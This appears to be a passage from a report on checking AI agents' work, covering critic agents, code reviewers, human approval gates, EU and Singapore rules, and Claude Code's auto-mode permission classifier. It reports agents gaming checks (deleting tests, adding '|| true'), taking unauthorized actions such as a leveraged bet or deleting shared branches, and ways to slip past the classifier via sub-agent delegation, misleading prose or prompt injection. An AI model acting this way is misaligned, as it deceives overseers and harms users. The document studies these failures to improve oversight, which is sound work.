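The paper multiplies the rates for each stage, gets 7.8%, and notes that this matches the observed 7.9%. The match can't show that the critics fail independently, because each rate covers only the sessions left over from the stage before. The product therefore has to equal the observed rate of 41 out of 522, apart from rounding.

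The 87.8% is also not a catch rate as the formula above defines it. Nobody checked whether the first drafts were wrong, so the figure includes any cases where a critic rejected good work and then accepted the next version. Users may also have accepted some wrong results. Retries used 38.6% of the credits in the 392 sessions, adding about 63% to the cost of everything else.

A small comparison tested a single agent and a team of agents on one task with a known answer, a $40 discrepancy between invoices and recorded expenses. The single agent found it in 6 of 10 trials and the team in 18 of 20. The systems differed in much more than their critics. If they were equally good, a gap this large in the team's favour would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

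*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that extra agents usually made results worse. The study ran six multi-agent designs and a single agent with the same model, GPT-4.1, and the same tools. Each attempted 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks three times. The last column compares their use of tokens, the units of text that models read and write and that providers charge for.

| Workflow | How it organizes agents | Correct | Tokens per task (single agent = 1) |
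|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent in control | 76.7% | 1 |
| EvoAgent | Evolves the agents' prompts | 79.7% | 1.27 |
| ChatEval | Agents debate | 74.9% | 4.34 |
| LLM-Debate | Agents debate | 74.7% | 1.39 |
| Jarvis | A controller delegates steps | 69.3% | 0.36 |
| CAMEL | Agents in set roles exchange messages | 68.6% | 0.33 |
| AutoGen | Agents converse | 67.9% | 0.49 |

The averages combine some very different results. ChatEval was 22 percentage points better than the single agent at following detailed instructions, but on a set of competition mathematics problems it got 4% right, while the single agent got 49%. Fu and colleagues also compared the first and final answers to 371 school mathematics problems from one ChatEval run, and found that the discussion had changed 36 answers from right to wrong and only 6 from wrong to right.

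Several differences could explain why these results look so much worse than those of Isotopes AI. Most of the six designs have agents discuss or divide up the work, and none of the comparisons isolates a verifier with a veto. Discussion can directly replace a right answer with a wrong one, while a veto can at most prompt the producer to break something that worked. The agents in each design also all ran on the same model, so they had little knowledge to add to each other's. The critics at Isotopes AI often had something concrete to find, such as an invoice number missing from the extracted data. Fu and colleagues also scored answers against an answer key, which is a harder test than whether a customer accepts the result.

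In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable result by choosing which steps to check. They first damaged individual steps in more than 100 workflows by changing a step's instructions, removing its context or replacing its output, and measured how much worse the final result became. Errors in the last step did the most harm because no later step could correct them. Errors in the first step were the next most harmful, followed by errors in steps that combined many inputs. When the budget is limited, their system checks steps in that order, and it was more accurate than random or evenly spaced checks at the same cost.

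The system also learns which kind of check to use for each step by weighing the expected gain in accuracy against the cost. A single check could multiply the cost of a step by up to 53, and more expensive checks were not always better. Accuracy was 18.3% higher on average than with no verification. Verification cost 26% less than with a method that searches for good workflows by trial and error.

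The main agent in these experiments was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and one type of check used a Llama model almost nine times as large. A weak producer leaves more errors to catch than GPT-4.1 does, so the gain may not carry over to stronger agents. Many of the checks also rewrite the output instead of accepting or rejecting it, so under the exclusion rule someone else still has to accept the result.

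The system starts later steps before a check has finished and discards their results if the check fails. This cut the time to a verified result by up to 48.7%. It suits calculations and drafts, but not actions that can't be undone, such as sending a payment.

### A code reviewer in daily use

OpenAI has tested a separate reviewer on a much larger scale. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that it reviewed every pull request inside the company and, by October 2025, more than 100,000 a day outside it. The reviewer uses the same underlying model as OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, but has extra training for its task. It can also read the whole code repository and run code. In tests, an earlier model with this access found more of the serious bugs and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines.

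The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely, and 46% of those comments led to a code change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. The lower rate for Codex could mean the reviewer is worse at judging its own model's code, or only that people and Codex work on different things. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. But when they gave it less computing time, its ability to find known bugs fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code, which is a reason for some caution.

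None of these figures gives a miss rate. A comment that led to a change was probably useful, but the 64% of Codex's pull requests that received no comment may contain bugs that the review missed.

OpenAI accepts more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore or switch off a noisy reviewer. The reviewer should raise a possible bug only if the expected benefit exceeds the effort of checking the comment plus the expected harm from a false alarm. That rule is sensible for an adviser but would be a poor one for a verifier whose silence counts as approval, because a reviewer that stays quiet when unsure would then approve the doubtful cases. Trębacz and colleagues themselves warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

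### When a second agent is worth its cost

A second agent pays for itself when

> error rate × (1 − miss rate) × cost of an accepted error > cost of a check + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

Suppose 10 of every 100 repairs are wrong, a check costs $2, and the verifier blocks 10% of good repairs at a cost of $20 each in developer time. Checking 100 repairs then costs $200, plus $180 for the nine false alarms. A verifier with a 20% miss rate catches eight wrong repairs, so it is worth using if an accepted error costs more than about $48. With a 60% miss rate, it catches four, and the threshold doubles to $95. A bug that charges customers twice would probably cost more than either amount, while a misspelled label on a settings page would not.

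The same calculation applies to a further verifier, except that the error rate is the share of work still wrong after the first check. With 2% of repairs still wrong, another verifier is worth adding only if it is much cheaper or catches much more expensive errors. Replacing the first verifier with a stronger model may be a better use of the money. Song's results fit this, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair.

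How much a verifier helps also depends on the task. Lu and colleagues found that verification helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles. Checking a completed Sudoku, for instance, is much easier than solving one. Verification helped less with factual questions, because a verifier that lacks the relevant fact can't check the answer. A second agent is therefore likely to repeat the first one's mistake when it has no new evidence and checking the work requires the same knowledge as doing it.

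The shop's original bug report could cause such a mistake because it doesn't mention customers who buy the same thing twice on purpose. Agents from two developers could both read the report and overlook those customers. A test with two genuine orders for the same item would expose the problem whichever model ran it, but somebody has to think of it. A person who knows the shop's customers may be more likely to think of it than a third model with the same bug report.

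An operator can measure much of this before paying for a second agent. The operator could collect bugs that its coding agent has introduced, give each candidate reviewer the faulty changes along with some good ones, and record which bugs each reviewer misses and how many good changes it blocks. The most useful addition is the reviewer that finds the bugs the current one misses, even if another candidate has a better overall score.

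## Which decisions are reserved for humans

An operator with well-tested AI reviewers may still want to reserve some decisions for humans. The two main reasons are that agents may make a decision badly and that somebody may have to be accountable for the result. If the operator requires human approval only because its AI reviewer misses too many bugs, it can drop the requirement once a better reviewer passes its tests, but a better reviewer changes little if the operator wants a named person who can explain the decision to a customer or an auditor.

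Someone needs to be answerable for what an agent does. In an example from Fortune (2026), a user asks an agent to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars, but the agent misreads its parameters, makes an unauthorized leveraged bet, and loses the money. Nobody currently has to repay the user. Researchers from Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and elsewhere have proposed a standard that would do for agents what escrow and insurance do for ordinary transactions. It could compensate the user even if no human had approved the trade. But an insurer can't explain why the trade went ahead, and people also want an explanation from whoever answers for a decision.

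### Four kinds of reserved decision

Many operators would first reserve for humans the actions that they can't undo or that reach people outside the organization. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes a simple gate for such actions in a public template for n8n, a platform where users connect apps and language models into automated workflows. A model drafts text from a submitted form, and the workflow sends the draft to a reviewer through Slack or email. If the reviewer approves, the workflow publishes the text. If nobody answers in time, the draft goes to a manager instead of being published.

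An error does more harm when nobody can reverse it, so an agent that is reliable enough for drafting may not be reliable enough for publishing. The organization also has to answer to outsiders for what it publishes or pays. GitHub requires less human review for some actions that are easy to reverse. According to Digital Magazin's *GitHub Governance für Agenten in Issues* (2026), agents that label, assign or close bug reports can rate their confidence in each action as high, medium or low. GitHub applies the high-confidence actions automatically and holds the others for a person. Agents are often overconfident about their own work, so their ratings would be a poor basis for releasing payments, but a person can correct a wrong label in seconds.

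Changes to permissions or to the checks themselves affect every later decision. If an agent weakens a test, every future change that the test should have stopped can get through. @IT's *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026), a Japanese summary of GitHub's guide to reviewing agents' pull requests, says that agents whose code fails may delete tests, skip a style check, or add `|| true` to a command so that the step passes even if the command fails. GitHub tells reviewers to demand an explicit justification before continuing.

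Meta lets some AI-written changes into its code without human review, unless the name of the prompt that produced them contains a word such as "test". This rule is crude because a prompt with another name may still edit a test. Humans keep these decisions because agents aren't reliable enough to make them, but a more capable model won't necessarily change that, since the agent would still gain from a weaker check.

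Final acceptance is the decision to put an artifact into use. In June 2026, GitHub stated that a human must review and merge the pull requests its coding agent creates. AI reviewers still miss enough issues to support that rule. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports GitHub's estimates that the cheapest version of its AI reviewer, Lite, catches 57% of issues, Balanced catches 61%, and Max, which combines eight reviewers, catches 67%. By that estimate, Max misses about a third of issues, at a median cost of $7.90 per review. The comparison is rough because GitHub tested Max only on internal reviews.

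Human reviewers may also know things that the agent doesn't. GitHub's guide mentions past incidents, unusual cases the team has run into, and operating limits that nobody has recorded in the repository. Some of this advantage would disappear if developers recorded this knowledge where an agent could read it. Teams would still need someone answerable, because the colleague who approves the shop's repair can be asked about it later.

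Overriding a failed check is sometimes right, because checks raise false alarms. But whoever overrides a check accepts a risk on behalf of everyone who relies on it, which is a good reason to have a named person decide, such as the expert who may overrule a failed check in formal mathematics. Another reason is that the agents Wang and colleagues studied dismissed most test failures, usually without checking. According to the newsletter Main Branch, anyone with write access to a GitHub repository could until recently dismiss a review that blocked a merge. Administrators can now name the users, teams or apps that may do so, and must leave apps off the list if they want to reserve the decision for humans.

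### Legal requirements in the EU and Singapore

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. The shop's coding agent would not normally count as high-risk. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

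For most high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a human to approve each decision in advance. A lender could let a system score applications while trained staff monitor the scores and overturn bad ones. However, EU data protection law separately restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The organization may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key lock, with humans holding both keys. The Act's introductory recitals allow one of the two people to be the person operating the system, whereas GitHub excludes the person who asked for the work. The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum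 where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match in these areas could do a lot of harm.

Under the original timetable, Article 14 was to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Anyone deploying a high-risk system should check the timetable in the current consolidated law rather than rely on the 2024 text.

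Singapore's guidance addresses agents more directly. Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes a white paper published in July 2026 by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, with banks and technology companies. The white paper proposes an industry framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), for agents that can act on their own, for example by initiating payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications. According to Fintech News Singapore, the framework sets out how an institution can authorize an action, trigger human review and record the decision, all before the action takes effect. Article 14 is less specific about timing and also allows people to reverse an output afterwards.

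In its guidelines on AI risk, MAS asks for controls in proportion to the risk, as Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB notes in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. MAS therefore does not expect a human to look at everything. Pan would send a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new recipient to a human, but not the routine assembly of documents. One reason is cost. Pan cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service AI agent, and model usage only 20–25%.

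Pan suggests measuring where human intervention catches serious problems or changes what the agent does. A human review gate may almost never change anything because the agent is good or because the reviewers aren't paying attention. Either way, the gate is hard to defend on grounds of reliability, though Pan accepts that it may still be necessary for audit or accountability.

### How rare human gates are

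Tang and colleagues examined 6,003 public n8n workflows that use language models. For each model in a workflow, their program followed the connections for up to six steps to see whether the output could reach an external service, such as email or a database. It then checked whether the path included a human approval step.

| Path from the model's output | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches an external service through automated logic or checks | 2,509 | 41.8% |
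| Reaches an external service without any detected control | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| Reaches an external service through a human approval step | 167 | 2.8% |
| Does not reach an external service | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| Program could not trace the model | 372 | 6.2% |

The 2.8% is a share of all 6,003 workflows, many of which have no external action to approve. Among the 4,268 whose output can reach an external service, about 4% have a human gate. Even this figure may be too high, because a workflow counts as human-gated even if only one of its paths has an approval step.

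The study may also miss some human control. The program recognized approval steps only by explicit signs, such as the phrase "wait for approval". A workflow that saves an email as a draft lets a person decide whether to send it, but doesn't need an approval step. Many public templates are also tutorials or demonstrations, and companies may add approval steps before using them. The figures describe how people design and share workflows, not how often a human approves an action in a working business.

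Automated checks do not fully replace a human gate. One template in the study extracts amounts from scanned invoices, repairs badly formatted output, removes duplicates and compares the result with existing records. It sends only ambiguous cases to a person. If the model misread an amount but returned a plausible number, the error could pass these checks.

### Copilot's approvals

GitHub has changed which decisions require a human several times in 2026, usually by letting administrators choose. In March, it let them waive the requirement that a person click to start automated workflows on Copilot's pull requests. GitHub warns that unreviewed code written by Copilot may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. An administrator who waives the requirement to get faster test results may therefore also be giving up human control over what that code can access.

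Since September, administrators have also been able to let an approval from Copilot's code reviewer count as a required one. GitHub doesn't say outright whether this applies to changes written by Copilot's coding agent, but it appears to. According to GitHub's October documentation, the approval satisfies the rule "the same way a teammate's approval would", with no exception listed for Copilot's own work. The instructions for reviewing the coding agent's pull requests require approval from "another reviewer" besides the person who asked for the work, but don't specify that this reviewer must be human. The June statement that required a human review predates the feature.

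If the shop turned the feature on for its payment code, the operator could probably ask Copilot for the repair, let Copilot approve it, and merge it. A human would still do the merge, but nobody except the operator would need to have seen the code. GitHub still advises users to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review.

The reviewer can also help write what it approves. Its comments have a "Fix with Copilot" button that lets the coding agent implement a suggestion and commit the fix directly to the same pull request. The new commit cancels any earlier Copilot approval, but the reviewer can then approve the fix it proposed. The extended version of C(x), which includes whoever requested a change, would disqualify a human reviewer who did the same.

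Administrators can reduce these risks by limiting which file paths Copilot may approve. Changes to AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and REVIEW.md should need human approval, because Copilot follows the instructions in the versions of these files in the branch under review. Copilot also skips some files, including `package.json`, which lists the outside code that a program depends on. GitHub's documentation doesn't explain whether Copilot can approve a pull request that contains skipped files, so it would be safer to require human approval for those too.

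Some of GitHub's changes add human control. Since August, administrators can require an extra approval for pull requests that Copilot creates from a Microsoft Teams discussion. Digital Magazin's *GitHub* gives the example of a repository that normally needs two approvals and would need three for these pull requests. GitHub says it wants to keep a human involved, and the extra approval would achieve this even where Copilot's approval counts, as long as Copilot can supply only one. In October, however, GitHub again shifted some decisions from humans to agents, with the general release of a mode in which a model approves commands it classes as clearly safe and leaves the rest to a human (Thomas, *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement*).

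### Changes that Meta merges without human review

Meta lets some code changes go live without any human reading them. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, RADAR, and the backlog that led to it. Over a year, changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents, and the typical human-submitted change roughly doubled in size. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

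Many of the AI-written changes come from RACER, an agent that follows prepared prompts called runbooks, for jobs such as removing unused code. A RACER change goes through these steps:

1. RADAR identifies the change as a bot's work and looks up the runbook that produced it. Over the previous 60 days, the runbook must have caused no production incidents, had few changes reversed or rejected, and merged enough changes for its record to mean something. Each runbook also has a daily limit, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes.
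2. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code covered by US financial-reporting law, and anything that needs additional reviews.
3. A machine-learning model estimates the risk that the change will cause an incident. Only changes below a set threshold continue.
4. A language model reads the code and sorts each edit into safe or risky categories. To pass, every edit must be in a safe category, and the model must rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.
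5. The change waits for a set period, during which a human can still reject it, and then merges.

A change that fails a check goes to a human reviewer. The usual thresholds depend on who or what wrote the change, though organizations within Meta can set their own.

| Source of the change | Changes that can pass the risk check | Does an AI read each change? |
|---|---|---|
| Script that always makes the same edit | No risk check | No, people approve the script once |
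| RACER runbook on the trusted list | Safest 50% | Yes |
| Other runbooks and AI bots | Safest 20% | Yes |
| Human developer | Safest 5% | Yes |

Human developers face the strictest risk threshold. They must also have a suitable role and belong to an on-call rotation, so somebody is responsible if the change breaks something. If their change passes, they can merge it immediately and get a human review afterwards. If it then passes a stricter check, it doesn't need that review either.

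RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720, with a peak of about 25,000 reviews a day. After Meta relaxed a risk threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, the approval rate reached 60.3%. Changes that RADAR reviewed were reversed at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth. Adams and colleagues give only these ratios, so the number of incidents is unknown.

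These ratios can't show that RADAR reviews code as well as people do, because RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk model with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. At that setting, the flagged changes would cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the rest, even before any review. The ratios also count all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 it did not merge. A fair test would randomly send some of the changes that passed every check to human reviewers.

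There is some more direct evidence from experts who examined the incidents. They apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, though the paper's wording is unclear. If so, human review would have made these changes little more reliable. RADAR also saved time, but it is hard to tell how much. Adams and colleagues report that the median time to finish a change fell by "over 330%", but a duration cannot fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took more than three or four times as long. The median time spent in review was 35% lower.

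People at Meta still make important decisions, but about rules instead of individual changes. They approve scripts, choose which runbooks to trust and set the thresholds. One organization within Meta set its threshold so loosely that bots' changes effectively skip the risk check and rely on the AI review. An organization with a long backlog has a reason to do this, so it would be sensible for someone outside it to approve the threshold, in keeping with Clark and Wilson's rule that whoever certifies a procedure may not run it.

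### Judging research proposals

RADAR works on changes that Meta can test beforehand and reverse afterwards. Decisions about which research to pursue allow neither, and models still seem to make them poorly. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would match 50%, or about nine fewer pairs than the best model.

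Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Two scored near chance and one below it. Recent gains in mathematics and programming therefore don't seem to have carried over to this kind of judgement. A laboratory that uses agents for safety research has good reason to let people choose between proposals, even if nobody outside the laboratory asks who chose. It should probably ask more than one person, because the human estimate implies that people also disagree with the experts' labels on nearly a quarter of the pairs.

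## Who approves an agent's action before it runs

An agent can do damage before anyone reviews its finished work. If the shop's coding agent deletes payment records while looking for duplicate charges, reviewing the repair the next day won't bring them back. Coding agents therefore also have a permission gate for individual actions. Until recently, this usually meant that the agent showed the user a command and waited for a yes or no.

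This gate controls whether an action may run, not whether the work is correct. The agent's first repair blocked customers' genuine second orders, but it would pass every gate described below because it consisted of ordinary edits to the shop's own code. As with checking the work, someone else has to make the decision, because agents tend to rate their own actions too favourably.

### Approval fatigue

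Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone isn't alarming. But users reject 39% of the plans it presents, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. The comparison is loose because a user may reject a harmless plan just to get a different one.

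The usual explanation is approval fatigue, where people who answer many similar prompts stop reading them. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit or a deadline rather than trust in the agent.

Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Some rules allow any Python command, and a Python script can do nearly everything the user can. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had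 the same kind of rule.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files and lists user review as a contributing cause in 105. In 80 of these, actions ran without a prompt because users had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A few reports fall into both groups.

People who review finished code may tire in a similar way. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 repeat reviewers. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient overall. However, the study didn't measure code quality, and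 the agents may have improved enough to justify part of the rise.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

For a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of auto mode, its automated reviewer, on the same commands. The full breakdown in the table is calculated from the totals and disagreements that Anthropic reports.

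| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the testers' poor results, because they approved more than four fifths of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

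The testers would also have added very little as a second check. They caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so the testers and auto mode together would have blocked 89.6%.

The artificial setting limits what these figures show about working developers. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so they had less reason to be careful than someone working on a real project, though knowing they were being evaluated might have made them more careful. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, while many real commands are harmful only in context. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands either side blocked in the experiment, so its comparison covers miss rates but not false alarms.

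### Better results from human reviewers

Human reviewers did much better in two smaller studies. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who decided whether to allow each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

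A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged. These included all seven unrequested actions, which people blocked 53.9% of the time. Cutting the number of prompts therefore didn't make people noticeably more careful.

The third group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, the group blocked about 40% of unrequested actions. Some of the approvals may have been reasonable, because a real user might welcome an unrequested call to the airport.

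The content of an approval prompt matters too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the user has approved the recipient and the prompt doesn't show where the file's contents came from.

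Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. The rate fell to 43.3% when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it also included the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. Arranging the same facts to show the combined consequence lowered the rate to 24.2%, though this last improvement could be due to chance. Volunteers took about 33 seconds to answer the fullest prompt, compared with 16 for the conventional one, and their approvals of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%.

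One likely reason for the better results is that bad actions were common in both studies, which encouraged people to keep looking for them. Anthropic's testers saw only one planted bad action in a whole session. Ordinary coding sessions are closer to Anthropic's experiment in this respect, and a developer who gets hundreds of prompts can't spend half a minute on each.

### The three tiers of auto mode

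Auto mode gives the decision to a second model, the classifier. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026, and Anthropic's documentation now lists it as the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an action falls into one of three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run immediately. So do commands that match a narrow rule written by the user, such as one that allows a particular test command. Auto mode suspends broad rules, like the one for any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.
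2. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the developer can review them later through version control. Certain protected files are an exception.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier. This includes other shell commands, web requests, outside tools, changes to files elsewhere on the computer, and requests to start a sub-agent.

Suppose the shop's developer uses Claude Code to fix the double charges. The agent reads the payment code under the first tier and edits it under the second. It then notices old duplicate records and tries to delete them from the live database. That command goes to the classifier, which should block it because the developer asked for a code fix and never mentioned the records.

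The classifier checks an action against a list of things to block, then against a list of exceptions, and finally considers what the user asked for. Anything the agent decided to do by itself counts as unauthorized. In one incident from Anthropic's own log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The classifier should block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

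The documentation's current list of blocked actions includes approving Claude's own pull request, merging one that no human has approved, and disabling automated checks. These blocks come close to enforcing the exclusion rule for single commands. But auto mode now lets the agent push to any ordinary branch, including main, although the earlier description listed direct pushes to main as something to block. An agent could therefore add unreviewed code without opening a pull request, unless the repository prevents it. The shop has to require review through a GitHub setting that covers direct pushes, because the classifier won't enforce it.

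### Two stages and their error rates

Reasoning about every action would be slow and expensive, so the classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word verdict and is told to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model receives the same input again, this time with instructions to reason before answering, and its second verdict is final.

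Anthropic measured both stages on real and synthetic cases:

| Test cases | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only overturn blocks, so it can reduce false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage missed. If 10 of every 10,000 actions are overeager, the second stage removes about 800 false alarms and lets through roughly one more bad action. That may be a sensible trade, since many people would switch off a reviewer that interrupted them 800 more times, but it would be a poor one for commands that could destroy the shop's payment records.

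An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but does more than the user authorized. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out actions nobody noticed. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted too little evidence of consent. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work.

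*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that auto mode missed a much larger share of unauthorized actions than Anthropic had reported for real use.

Anthropic has since changed the classifier. The rates in the table come from Sonnet 4.6, but the default model is now Sonnet 5. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks adding synthetic attacks to records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of these attacks to strengthen the classifier, its miss rate across the attack sets fell from 12% to 7%. On a set that Anthropic never saw, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

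### Information withheld from the classifier

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls, and a file of standing instructions for the project. Claude Code leaves out the agent's prose and the tool results.

The classifier doesn't receive the agent's prose, because the prose could mislead it, for example by stating that a branch "is definitely agent-owned". Brown and colleagues found that a single false sentence sometimes misled the model judges they tested. The classifier doesn't receive tool results either, because they may contain a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has planted in a web page or file for the agent to follow. This prevents the injection from misleading the classifier directly. The agent still receives tool results, so a separate program first scans each one and adds a warning if something looks suspicious.

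When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on the overeager actions, perhaps because the longer transcript gave the agent's framing more influence. With only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest bad actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

The drawback is that the classifier often can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent asks to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have looked it up or made it up. Anthropic has restored some of the missing information without relying on the agent's account. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether any unsaved work exists and passes the result to the classifier.

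The classifier also can't see the code of a program that was already in the project. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the script's text appears in the earlier tool call, but an existing script appears only as a name in a command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that also deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

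Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks under auto mode, compared with 71.6% when the agent ran without approval. Wu and colleagues used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, so these figures reflect the design of auto mode more than Anthropic's own service.

Their alternative, Caper, runs a command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access, then gives a reviewing model a short report of the files changed and the connections attempted. If the reviewer blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. Replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code cut the rate of harm from 62.7% to 6.9% and false blocks of the safe twins from 3.9% to 2.0%.

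Giving the reviewer more text was a poor substitute for a report of observed effects. In a separate comparison, when the reviewer read only the command, harm occurred in 44.1% of the dangerous tasks, and the reviewer blocked 52.0% of the safe twins. With the full conversation, harm fell to 17.6%, but the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the twins. Adding the report reduced harm to 7.8% and blocked twins to 1.0%.

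In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, which resembles the shop's problem, an agent's database update would also have dropped three tables. Auto mode allowed the update, but Caper's reviewer blocked it because the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The agent then made a backup and ran only the needed part of the update.

A trial run works only for effects that stay inside the copy. Caper can't rehearse a real payment or an email, because nobody can roll those back. A program can also behave differently in the real run than it did in the trial. Neither of the study's benchmarks included attacks designed with Caper in mind.

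### Sub-agents and repeated denials

An agent could get around the classifier by delegating a forbidden action to a sub-agent. In the sub-agent's session, the lead agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. If the lead agent tells the sub-agent to delete duplicate records, the deletion looks like something the user asked for.

Anthropic's documentation describes three checks on work that a lead agent delegates to a sub-agent. The classifier reviews the task before the sub-agent starts, while it is still clear that the idea came from an agent rather than the user. Each of the sub-agent's actions then goes through the ordinary approval check. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and its report before the lead agent reads the report, because a prompt injection could have taken control of the sub-agent partway through.

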